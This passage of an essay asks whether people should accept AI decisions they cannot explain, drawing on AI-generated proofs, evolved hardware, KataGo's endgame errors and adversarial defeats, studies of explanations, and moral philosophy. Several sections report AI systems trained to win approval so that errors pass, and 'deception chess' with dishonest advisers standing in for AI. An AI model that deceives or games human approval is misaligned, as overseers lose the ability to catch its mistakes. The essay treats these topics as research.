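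Alpöge's proof was verified within a day. The work of Rubinstein and Holtz is mostly exposition, and digestion had barely begun by early December. Tao thinks canonicalization is the slowest and most valuable stage, because many applications become possible only after it. He says the four-colour theorem still lacks the right proof.

Tao expects AI systems to produce proofs faster than people can check them, and checked proofs faster than anyone can write them up. The queue of unexplained decisions can therefore grow at several stages, and extra checking power will not help if too few people are willing to referee papers. Tao wants mathematicians to respond by giving less credit for solving a problem first and more for explaining and reviewing solutions.

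Tao also thinks an explanation can be too polished. A human author who struggled with a step often leaves signs of it, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. An AI system may make the hard step look as easy as the routine ones, which makes the text pleasant to read but hard to learn from. He adds that AI-written proofs currently often cover trivial points at length and the most interesting ones only briefly.

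AI systems can sometimes write an acceptable proof without help from a human editor. In the second round of First Proof, an independent test, mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts judged the answers of four AI systems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. These proofs were short enough for a referee to read, so the result is encouraging for ordinary research problems but is weaker evidence about proofs with millions of lines.

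Tao concludes that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". By this standard, Alpöge's proof was incomplete when he released it.

This is close to the explanation test, but Tao applies it to a different decision. He asks mathematicians not to treat a theorem that Lean has checked as a finished contribution. If Lean had checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician could follow his advice and still be certain that the hypothesis is true.

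### What others would accept

Before Alpöge's announcement, interviewers had spent about a year and a half asking mathematicians how they would feel about a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human could understand. HeadTopics summarises their answers. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said he would not count a Lean proof 20 billion tokens long that nobody could read as a proof of the hypothesis.

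Leo de Moura, who created Lean, was more welcoming. He would check the formal statement, run several different kernels and compare the results. If these checks gave him high confidence, he would call the proof a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. People could then study it part by part. The checks in November followed much the same procedure, and work on shorter versions began soon afterwards.

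Litt said people might not understand a proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated for a person to read in a lifetime. He expected many mathematicians to work on a badly explained proof, with AI help. A proof of the second kind would make him more confident of something he already believed, but it would hardly change his work. The original Riemann code seemed to be of this kind because reading it would take 30 years. The compact version suggests that padding caused much of the difficulty, though nobody yet knows how much the remaining 76,000 lines can be shortened.

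Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent user of Lean, joked before the announcement about pressing a button and getting a billion lines of definitions with no reason for any of them. He told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. After Alpöge's release he said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard has spent years promoting formal proof, but he wants an explanation as well as a formal proof.

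Eugenia Cheng goes further and doesn't think the AI-generated proof is mathematics. In an article quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. The comparison works if the purpose is the climb, but someone who needs to know what is at the summit would be happy with the helicopter. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, wrote its rules before such proofs existed and as of early December had not decided whether to pay.

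### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

As Yates points out, hundreds of theorems rest on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading Alpöge's code. For example, Gary Miller published a test in 1976 that can show whether a number n is prime. If the generalised hypothesis is true, it is enough to run the test with every whole number up to

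2(ln n)².

For a 100-digit number, this means about 106,000 runs. Alpöge's code covers the generalised hypothesis too, so Miller's test now has the guarantee it lacked. Computer scientists already had other guaranteed tests, but the example shows that people can safely use a theorem whose proof they don't understand, as long as they understand what it states.

Extending the method requires more. On 29 November the company Axiom announced that it had adapted the proof to zeta functions for other families of number systems. Its code takes three published theorems as axioms, and someone still has to check that it states them correctly. If the extension is correct, people and AI systems working together learned enough from the proof to reuse it within ten days, possibly without any one person being able to explain the whole argument.

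Publishing an unexplained proof also lets others explain it. Sernau's group, Rubinstein and Holtz all built on code that Alpöge released before he had mastered it. If he had waited until he could give the kind of talk Tao wants, they would have started later, and he would have had to do most of the explaining alone or with Claude.

OpenAI claims to have a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Instead of publishing it, the company gave it to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. This protects other mathematicians from wasting time on a proof that might be wrong, but it leaves only five people to look for a mistake or an explanation, compared with about ninety for the Masullo manuscript.

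## Telling an unexplained insight from an unexplained mistake

Engineers rarely have a proof that an unfamiliar design will work, but they can usually build and test it. If it passes, they know it works under the test conditions. Unless they also know why it works, they may not be able to tell which other conditions would make it fail.

### A circuit with unconnected parts that mattered

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that a computer found by trial and error. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells that a computer can quickly rewire. The circuit had to tell a high tone from a low one, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 cells but no clock, which would have made the tones easy to time. A cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, but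 one cycle lasted about a thousandth of a second for the low tone and a ten-thousandth for the high tone. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits determined the wiring. The program started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. It kept the best string and bred 49 others from the better scorers, with a few random changes in each. Every test took five seconds, so 5,000 rounds took about

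50 × 5,000 × 5 seconds ≈ 14 days.

Even this simple score needed a correction, because quirks in the measurement gave small scores to useless circuits that just copied the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them.

The final circuit separated the tones without visible error and used only 32 cells. Thompson identified these by holding cells at a constant output and checking whether the circuit still worked. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

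Nobody could have predicted from the circuit's near-perfect score which new conditions it would work in. It gave the right output at every frequency Thompson tried above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz, although the search had used only two frequencies. It also worked across the range of about 10°C that the chip had been exposed to during the search, but made occasional errors when the chip was hotter or colder. Its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, and it also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

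Chips of the same model still differ. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four modern chips and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Conventional digital designs leave enough margin to tolerate such differences, but an evolved circuit may depend on them. The researchers also evolved an oscillator, scoring the circuits by counting their pulses for one second. The best circuit hit the target count, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and in later measurements it missed the target by up to 100 pulses a second.

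Thompson and a colleague later spent months trying to understand the tone circuit. They found that all activity in it stopped within 20 billionths of a second whenever the incoming wave went high. When the wave went low again, the circuit somehow responded according to how long the high part had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips did this. They could explain how the rest of the circuit turned a tiny initial difference into a steady output, but not where the difference came from. They guessed that a small charge slowly built up or leaked somewhere in the chip.

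Some unusual circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which a five-second test would almost certainly miss. The partial explanation showed that the tone circuit was very unlikely to do this, because it returned to the same fixed state in every cycle. An engineer who requires a complete explanation would still have to reject the circuit, but one who asks only for a reason to rule out particular failures could accept it for some uses.

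Testing under more varied conditions also helped. Thompson continued the search on five chips at once, at the extremes of temperature and power supply that he wanted the circuit to tolerate. Four of five attempts produced a reasonably robust circuit.

### An antenna for the wrong orbit

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three satellites about half a metre across. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved the antennas in a simulator, which scored each design by how strongly it would transmit and receive in the required directions. The results looked like bent paper clips, and the researchers thought an expert would have been unlikely to design them.

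The first design had four identical arms. Engineers built it and it met the mission's requirements. But while it was in flight tests, NASA moved the satellites to a much lower orbit, where the antenna also had to work directly above and near its own axis. The four-armed design could not do this because its symmetry left a blind spot there.

The antenna's shape was strange, but this failure was easy to explain. The researchers could therefore see that a few more rounds of search on four-armed designs would not help. They switched to a single arm, changed the scoring and had a new prototype in less than a month. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, they built and tested two new designs, and NASA approved one for the mission. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, carrying the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

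Before the launch, NASA confirmed in a test chamber that the new design met the requirements. Engineers also tested conventional and evolved antennas on a model of the satellite. Two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each kind achieved 80%, and two evolved ones achieved 93%. An engineer could endorse the evolved antenna on these results without understanding each bend in the wire, because the laws of electromagnetism are well known and the chamber measures what the antenna has to do. The engineers also knew where the satellites were going, which mattered, as the first antenna shows.

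### Chips and detectors that puzzled their makers

In 2024 a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University used deep learning to design parts of wireless chips. Engineers normally start from familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust their dimensions. The Princeton system started from the performance an engineer wanted and searched for any metal pattern that would provide it. The patterns looked random, and Sengupta said people could not really understand them. But when his group built and measured some of the circuits, they worked. He also said human designers were still needed to correct faulty designs.

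Those measurements are good evidence about the circuits the group built but weaker evidence about the system's next design, because a learned model can be wrong about a shape that differs greatly from those in its training data. With a chip, the manufacturer can test that design by making a prototype.

A prototype gravitational-wave detector may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. These detectors use lasers and mirrors, kilometres apart, to measure tiny distortions of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 detector designs that a search program had found. In simulation, these designs did better than physicists' plans for the next generation of detectors.

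Adhikari found the program's first designs incomprehensible. One of them sent light around an extra ring, about three kilometres long, before it reached the sensor. The researchers took months to work out that the ring reduced quantum noise and used an idea Russian physicists had described decades earlier. That explanation gave people a reason to believe in the design that didn't come from the simulation. For designs that nobody has explained, the simulation is so far the only evidence, and a source of noise that it leaves out could ruin a detector.

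This has happened with simpler devices. John Koza's group evolved many electronic circuits in a simulator but could not build them, because simulators allow things that real components don't, such as extremely high currents. Dharna and colleagues argue that researchers should treat surprising outputs as candidates and filter them by experiment. Where experiments are cheap, researchers then have little need to recognise an insight in advance. But physicists have to choose which detector design to spend money on before anyone can test it at full scale, so an explanation is very useful to them.

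### Where a superhuman Go program goes wrong

The earlier evidence about unexplained Go moves relied heavily on the program KataGo to evaluate the moves. KataGo is far stronger than any person, but it makes mistakes, some of which researchers can identify with certainty.

*Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tests the Go program KataGo on endgame puzzles in which most of the board is already settled. The remaining fights don't affect each other, so an exact solver can analyse them separately and combine the results into perfect play. The 22 hardest puzzles came from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly.

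Using its strong network and a short search, KataGo found a winning move in about 16 of the 22. On easier positions from later in such endings, it was right 98% of the time. However, a player has to get every move right to keep a half-point lead. When KataGo played a set of these winning positions to the end against the solver, it won 90.8% of them.

Letting KataGo search for longer did not reliably help. With the strong network, its success rate first rose and then fell as the search grew from 100 positions to more than 100,000. In one puzzle only one move wins, and KataGo never settled on it. After about 25,000 positions, almost all of its search was going to a losing move. In another, it found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. It had rated the losing moves almost as highly as the winning ones throughout.

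These results are a problem for anyone who wants to confirm a strange move by running KataGo for longer, especially when the disputed advantage is small, as it often is when KataGo disagrees with a professional. They don't show how often KataGo errs in ordinary games, because Berlekamp and Wolfe composed their puzzles to be difficult and a mistake in them may lose only a point.

People can also overrate a program when they have no exact answers to compare it with. Husna and Müller give the example of awari, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. Experts had assumed that the two best programs were almost perfect. After researchers solved the game completely, they found that the programs had chosen a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

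### A strange human move that programs missed

Sometimes people have the insight and the program misses it. A Japanese collection from 1713 contains a Go problem that many players consider the hardest ever composed. Its main line includes a very odd-looking move, called the guzumi, which people found after years of study. Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo's creator David Wu worked, reported on its blog that earlier programs almost completely failed on the problem, missing many of the key moves. KataGo also missed many of them at first.

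Wu then trained KataGo on this problem for a week. About 70% of its practice games began from the problem or from variations that people had studied, but he did not tell it which moves people thought were best. It rediscovered the guzumi only in the last few days. Someone who had relied on the program before this training would have rejected a move that it later recommended.

The best human analysis had Black winning by three points, but by the end KataGo had proposed three new moves and estimated that White would win by one or two. Michael Redmond, a professional player, helped with a preliminary analysis. Early human study seemed to support the new moves, but Wu did not consider the question settled, because KataGo was still badly over- or underconfident in some variations. Players could still investigate by playing out each disputed line against the program's best replies and seeing which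 evaluation held up.

### Opponents that search for mistakes

A program's mistakes matter more if somebody is looking for them. Tony Wang and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. According to Husna and Müller, these programs won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead and more than 97% when it used some search. Amateurs could beat these programs.

KataGo's excellent record had given no sign of this, because hardly any of its millions of games contained the kind of position that these opponents created. In the earlier X-ray example, the equivalent would be scans from a machine that appears nowhere in the program's record.

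In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness and trained a new opponent against each improved program.

| Defence | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---:|
| KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training | 91% |
| Researchers repeatedly trained new opponents and retrained the program against them | 81% |
| Researchers used a different type of neural network | 78% |

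The defences did protect against some of the old opponents, so testing against only those would have made the programs look much safer than they were. The percentages are for opponents trained to defeat one program, and ordinary players would lose to that program nearly every time.

Unusually, people watching these games could often see mistakes that the program did not detect. A competent player watching KataGo might have stopped it in time, but might also have stopped AlphaGo's move 37. Catching some blunders is useful only if people don't also reject too many good moves, and the only way to find out is to measure both.

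### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how explanations affect people's use of AI advice in two simpler tasks, judging whether reviews were positive or negative and answering questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI system was about as accurate as the participants, and some participants saw explanations along with its advice. People with AI advice did better than either people or the system alone, but adding explanations did not improve the results. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

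In the earlier cost model, the explanations raised both e, the share of correct decisions that people endorse, and a, the share of wrong decisions that they endorse. Suppose each share rises by ten percentage points. If a system makes 900 correct decisions and 100 wrong ones, people will endorse 90 more correct decisions and 10 more wrong ones. That is an improvement if endorsing a wrong decision does less than nine times as much harm as endorsing a correct one does good. But a notice telling people to trust the system more might have had the same effect.

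Sunnie Kim and colleagues found something similar with chatbots in a study published in 2025, in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether they were correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions is encouraging because it means people noticed at least some of them. But noticing contradictions would not help against a wrong explanation that is consistent.

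Training a model to win approval can make its mistakes harder to catch. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human-style feedback and then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. If developers reward a system for passing the explanation test, the share of its mistakes that pass may therefore rise during training, even if the people applying the test don't change.

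Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people had to find the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Tracing the route through a hard maze took effort, so many people accepted the suggested exit without checking it. Explanations that were easy to check reduced this overreliance in hard mazes, and so did a larger reward for correct answers. People in other experiments may therefore have relied too much on the AI partly because checking its explanation took almost as much work as doing the task.

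None of these experiments tested superhuman insights. The participants could have solved most of the problems themselves with enough time and the right background. A wrong answer about a book review also differs from a losing Go move that looks as brilliant as a winning one. The experiments show that an explanation can increase agreement without improving judgement, but not how large this effect would be for decisions beyond human ability.

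### Advisers who lie

Chess comes closer to the situation that worries defenders of the explanation test. In 2023 members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, organised games of "deception chess". In the basic version, a weak player faces a stronger opponent with help from three expert advisers. One adviser wants the player to win, and the other two secretly want her to lose. All three can recommend moves, explain them and criticise each other, and the player has to decide whom to believe.

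The advisers represent AI systems that understand a problem much better than the person in charge, some of which may be dishonest. Unlike the experiments with reviews and mazes, the game includes explanations from someone who is trying to get a wrong decision accepted. A dishonest adviser can recommend good moves for most of the game, build up trust and then suggest one that loses. Suppose the player spots 90% of such traps. If the advisers set ten of them, her chance of avoiding them all is

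0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The honest adviser can improve the player's chances by showing how the opponent would punish a bad move. But the dishonest advisers can argue the same way against a good move, and the player may not be able to calculate far enough to see which line is sound.

The forum's members played too few games to estimate how often players were fooled. The results would also depend on the gap in skill between player and adviser, since a strong club player might see through advice that would mislead a beginner. A useful study would vary this gap and measure how quickly players' judgement gets worse as it grows. A chess program could mark each recommended move as good or bad, to show separately how often players reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice.

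### The rates that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would need strange decisions known to be right or wrong, which exact solvers for chess and Go endings can supply. The wrong ones should be real errors by strong programs, such as KataGo's losing endgame moves, because deliberately silly moves would be too easy to reject. People would judge each decision with and without an explanation.

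The ratio of e to a shows how much an endorsement is worth:

odds of being correct after endorsement = odds before × e/a.

The table shows four possible results, assuming half of the strange decisions are correct. Its last column uses the earlier cost model to show when the explanation test is better than both acting on every decision and acting on none.

| Correct decisions endorsed (e) | Wrong decisions endorsed (a) | Endorsed decisions that are correct | The test is best if harm ÷ gain is between |
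|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.11 and 9 |
| 20% | 2% | 91% | 0.82 and 10 |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 0.5 and 1.1 |
| 30% | 60% | 33% | Never |

The first result would remove most of the worry about lost insight. In the second, an endorsement would be just as trustworthy, but people would lose four out of five correct decisions. Supporters of the test and those who think it rejects good decisions could both accept that result and still disagree about whether the test is worth that loss. In the third, people would agree with almost everything, so they would do better to look for a record, a certificate or a trial. In the fourth, the test would make things worse.

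If e were 60% and a were 50%, researchers would need about 390 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To support a claim that people endorse fewer than 1% of wrong decisions, they would need about 300 wrong decisions, with none endorsed.

To find out whether the false rejections are systematic, researchers would have to measure e separately for decisions slightly better than an expert's and for those far better. If e was 90% for the first group and 20% for the second, the test would be rejecting most of the most valuable decisions. Researchers could then give people a month with each decision instead of an hour. If e rose to 80% while a stayed at 2%, the test's main drawback would be delay.

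They would also need to measure *a* twice, once with honest mistakes and once with explanations from a system that is trying to get wrong decisions accepted. People who catch nearly all honest mistakes might still miss most of the deceptive explanations.

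## Decisions about values, where no outcome shows who was right

Researchers can use a solver to identify the correct moves in a chess ending, then count how often people endorse a correct move or a wrong one. They have no equivalent way to check whether a city should spend its last million on a hospice or a playground. The explanation test is also meant for decisions like this, so it matters how much of the evidence from games and proofs applies to them.

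Lee Sedol could not see why AlphaGo had played move 37, but he knew what would make it a good move. Similarly, mathematicians knew what the proof of the Riemann hypothesis established before anyone understood how it did so. In both cases, people had agreed on the goal before the machine surprised them. When a system recommends the hospice, people may disagree about what the goal should be.

Games and proofs show that a decision can have good grounds that nobody can yet explain, but not that this ever happens with judgements about what matters. Whether it can happen depends on what makes such a judgement right, and philosophers disagree about that in much the same way as the definition and filter readings of the test differ.

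### If endorsement makes the judgement right

Constructivists think that value judgements are true because of something in the outlook of the people who make them. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defends this as an account of value in general, not only as a way to reach particular moral or political principles. On her view, a claim about what someone has reason to do is true if it follows from the standpoint of a creature that already values some things. If a woman wants above all to live, and her infected leg will kill her, she has a reason to let a surgeon remove it, even if she can't bear the thought.

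If this is right, the proper endorser can't reject a correct judgement, just as on the definition reading. Someone who thinks the test has excluded a moral insight can then object only that the wrong person was asked to endorse it.

This complaint is still serious. If Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, cares about 50 things and a plan affects all of them, he has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs to weigh against each other. He might easily reject what his own values imply, just as a mathematician might reject a theorem that follows from axioms she accepts. But a program like Lean's checker can start from the axioms mathematicians have written down, and nobody has a list of Lonnie's values for it to start from.

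It is also unclear whose standpoint counts. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) think Street must accept the claim that a woman called Ann has reason to buy a calculator. They argue that this claim doesn't follow from Ann's own practical point of view or from that of an agent in general.

### Choosing the endorser

In *Why idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks why, if a person's endorsement makes a decision right, it should matter whether she is calmer or better informed. You keep the battery in your watch charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a failing battery would do no harm. Enoch argues that requiring an idealised endorser needs a similar justification. David Sobel tried to answer this challenge, and Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

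Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, is sympathetic to these views but finds no satisfactory way to choose the endorser. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, which compute something that the ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and warns Joe that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe is right by definition if he is the proper endorser, but otherwise he may be little more than an alien who started out as Joe.

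Requiring full information would not settle a decision about values, even if the procedure ignored what the ordinary person thinks of it. Someone who knows every fact still has to choose how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. Requiring him to be calm and full of empathy as well already relies on values. The order in which he learns things may also matter. He could read ten novels in 3,628,800 different orders, and some of those orders might leave him with different values.

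The ordinary person could choose the procedure herself. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value, and she could choose badly. Some people would happily lock in their present beliefs before learning anything that might upset them.

Asking which procedure her idealised self would choose is circular, because someone must first decide how to idealise her. A procedure can also cause people to approve of it. If someone brainwashed Carlsmith into caring only about paperclips, he might later believe the brainwashing had shown him what matters. More checking doesn't remove the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking about a question for a thousand years, and wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

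The explanation test has the same difficulty because an explanation can change the person who hears it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods. An altruist who knows this may refuse to read it, but if she reads it, she will be glad she did. Under the test, her judgment after the explanation is the one that counts, so the egoist's view prevails. Carlsmith suggests being suspicious of persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. That would rule out hypnotic patterns on a screen but not the novel, which works through its content.

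Some endorsers may still be better than others. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible version of himself would want to spend his life eating bricks. Suppose 100 versions of a person, each produced by a different reasonable procedure, consider a plan. If 97 of them reject it, she has good reason to reject it without deciding which procedure is best. If they split 55 to 45, she has to choose whom to listen to, and Carlsmith thinks this choice partly creates her values. He would readily defer to a slightly wiser version of himself, but less confidently as the versions became stranger.

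### If the judgement is right whoever endorses it

Realists such as Enoch think that some value judgements are true regardless of what anyone would endorse. *The despair of normative realism bot* explains that the most ambitious realists believe in facts about value beyond all the facts about the natural world. Carlsmith, replying to a reader, distinguishes realists who think ideal endorsers would always converge on the truth from those who think they might not. Only the second group allows for a correct judgement that even an ideal endorser rejects, but both allow for one that every living person rejects. On either view, a moral counterpart of AlphaGo's move 37 is therefore possible.

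University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* argues that powerful machines should be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, because people treat each other and other creatures so badly. Suppose such a machine tells a city that it is seriously wrong to name children after living relatives, and nobody can follow its reasons. Go players could test AlphaGo's move 37 with stronger programs, but if the city gives up the custom, there may be no later outcome that shows whether the machine was right. A machine with badly flawed values could have made the same recommendation.

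People's endorsement may be a poor guide here. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that evolution strongly shaped what people value, and asks realists how that influence relates to independent truths about value. If there is no relation, people's agreement with such truths is largely luck. People would then endorse correct judgements (rate e in the earlier cost model) about as often as wrong ones (rate a), and the explanation test would have no advantage. Street takes this as a reason to reject realism. A realist can reply that evolution pushed people towards some truths, such as that pain is bad. Even so, there would be little reason to trust people's reactions to questions their ancestors never faced, which is where a machine's moral insights would be most surprising.

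A machine's record could offer some help. Phillips (2020), in *Moral Knowledge*, reviews a book of that name in which the philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that ordinary observation can count against a moral belief. Suppose you are 80% sure that a practice is seriously wrong, and then discover that your most upright friend does it every week. You think there is a 2% chance that she would do this if it were wrong, and a 20% chance if it were not. Your odds that it is wrong should fall from 4 to

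4 × (2/20) = 0.4,

which is a probability of about 29%. Or you might conclude that your friend is less upright than you thought. Phillips notes that the bare facts of such a case don't dictate which belief to revise.

An AI system could in principle take the friend's role. But people would have to judge its character by its answers to moral questions they think they have already settled. A system could agree with them on 1,000 such questions because it is good at predicting what people think. Its agreement would then give them little reason to trust it when it disagreed with everyone about the next question.

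### A reservoir before a storm

Most real decisions combine value judgements with facts. Phillips describes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's distinction between pure normative claims, which include no claims about natural facts, and mixed ones, which do. For example, "That an action would cause pain is a reason not to do it" is pure, while "The operators ought to open the dam tonight" is mixed, because it depends on the weather as well as on what matters.

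People already treat the two parts differently when they take advice. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* discusses John, who wants to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar. He asks a friend which one that is and follows her answer, which seems normal. It seems much odder if he relies only on her word to decide that eating meat is permissible.

A split test would apply the same distinction to AI decisions. People would have to understand and endorse the value part, while a record or a check could stand in for an explanation of the factual part. Suppose a reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres of water and now holds 90 million. If it overflows, it will flood the town below. If the operators release water and little rain follows, farms may run short in August. The amount left after the storm is

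water now + inflow − release.

An AI system forecasts the inflow in a way nobody can explain, but the rest of the calculation is arithmetic. If the operators hold the water, the town floods when more than 10 million cubic metres flow in. Releasing 15 million raises that limit to 25 million, and releasing 40 million raises it to 50 million. For each choice, the table gives the forecast chance of a flood and the chance that the farms run short of water.

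| Release | Chance of a flood | Chance of a shortage | Best choice if a flood is |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 5% | Less than 0.67 times as bad as a shortage |
| 15 million m³ | 10% | 15% | 0.67 to 5.6 times as bad |
| 40 million m³ | 2% | 60% | More than 5.6 times as bad |

The last column comes from finding the choice with the lowest value of

w × chance of a flood + chance of a shortage,

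where w is how many times as bad a flood is as a shortage. Residents don't have to agree on an exact figure. A farmer who thinks a flood is twice as bad and a shopkeeper who thinks it is five times as bad should both prefer to release 15 million. Someone who thinks it is nine times as bad should prefer 40 million.

They also have to decide who bears the risk. The largest release protects the town at the farmers' expense, so the farmers might accept it only if the town pays them when their crops fail. Everyone can discuss that arrangement without understanding the forecast.

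Operators can build up a record of the forecast's accuracy. The inflow doesn't depend on how much they release, so every storm tests the system even if they ignore its advice. When it gives a 10% chance of an inflow above some level, that should happen about one time in ten. The value judgment also determines how accurate the forecast needs to be. If residents settle on w = 9, the largest release is better than the middle one as long as it lowers the chance of a flood by more than 45/9 = 5 percentage points. The forecast puts the reduction at 8 points, so it can be somewhat wrong without changing the decision.

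A strict explanation test would make the operators rely on a forecast they could follow, which might be less accurate. A test based only on the system's record would let the system decide how much a flooded home matters compared with a failed harvest, and it isn't qualified to decide that, however many accurate forecasts it has made. The split test avoids both problems, but it would still reject a correct choice of w that nobody could explain.

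Whether people should accept that loss depends on why moral deference seems suspicious. McGrath thinks that people care about understanding why an action is right as well as about doing it. If so, the residents have a reason to insist on an explanation however wise the system is. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues instead that deference seems suspicious because, in the cases that seem worst, the adviser knows no more and reasons no better than the person she advises, so he has no good reason to replace his view with hers. That objection would not apply to an AI system that really was better informed and less biased about moral questions. On this account, the ban on unexplained value judgements could lapse once people knew they had such a system, but they have no obvious way to find out.

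### When the two parts won't separate

Developers can build a value judgement into a forecast without telling anyone. Suppose they want to be on the safe side, so they make each past flood count nine times as much in training as each case without one. A system that would otherwise have reported a probability p now tends to report

9p / (9p + 1 − p).

A true chance of 10% becomes 50%, and 2% becomes about 16%. If residents then apply their own weight of nine, they count the flood danger twice. This would be visible in the record, because floods would follow only about a tenth of the 50% forecasts.

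It would not expose a bad choice of what to forecast. "The farms run short" could mean that 40 farms each lose 1% of their crop or that one farm loses everything. The table also has no column for fish or for 12 cabins that the releases might damage. Every forecast in the table could be accurate even if the table left out what some people cared about most.

The system also chooses which schedules to show. There may be thousands, including one that spares both the town and the farms but loses money for the company that sells the dam's electricity. If the system leaves that one out, residents can understand and endorse everything they see and still make a choice that suits the company. The operators could let each group ask for the schedule that is best for it, or have a second system look for omissions. But listing how each of 1,000 schedules affects each of 20 groups would take 20,000 entries,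 so someone still has to decide what to leave out.

Some decisions have hardly any factual part that can be separated from the value judgment. Suppose a system recommends moving a woman with dementia into a care home because she will be better off there. Nurses can record how well she sleeps and how often she cries. But if she sleeps better and no longer recognises her daughter, they can't tell from those records whether the system was right. They first have to decide what "better off" means for her, and the system's prediction already relied on some answer to that question.

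Galaxy Joe's patterns of light pose the opposite problem. The system might predict exactly what the mirrors will do, but residents could not judge how much the result should count because they have no concept of what is supposed to be good about it.

### Evidence without a known answer

Researchers can learn something about how reliable people's endorsements are even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a system argues to one group that w should be above 5.6 and to a similar group that it should not. If the question has a right answer, one of these positions is correct. If the system convinces 70% of the first group and 65% of the second, e/a is either 70/65 or 65/70. Both are close to 1, so a person's endorsement after hearing this system is almost no evidence that the position is correct. If it convinces 70% and 20%, the ratio is either 3.5 or 0.29, and the experiment can't show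 which. The experiment can therefore show that people's endorsements are unreliable, but it can't prove that they are reliable.

A similar experiment could address Carlsmith's worry about the order in which people learn things. Researchers could give several hundred people the same ten arguments in random orders. If people who started with similar values ended up far apart because of the order, their final endorsements would depend partly on chance. If they ended up close together, it would matter less which of them gave the endorsement. Realists could not treat that agreement as proof, because people may share mistakes.

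Some apparent moral insights may turn out to be factual ones. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants to make his new puppy happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. A system that told him to stop taking it to the park might seem callous until someone opened the puppy up and saw that it was a robot. Under the split test, the system's advice would need a factual check rather than a moral argument.

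McGrath points out, in a passage Phillips quotes, that countless people who thoroughly understood the claim that slavery is unjust would once have found it obviously false. They were like the customer who understood the case for the warranty and declined it. The main reasons against slavery were short enough for anyone to follow. If only slave owners had judged the case for abolition, it would have failed because they were the wrong judges, not because the reasons were hard to explain. However, historical examples are a biased sample, because people can only list the moral errors they eventually recognised. Any insight that nobody ever understood would be missing from the list.

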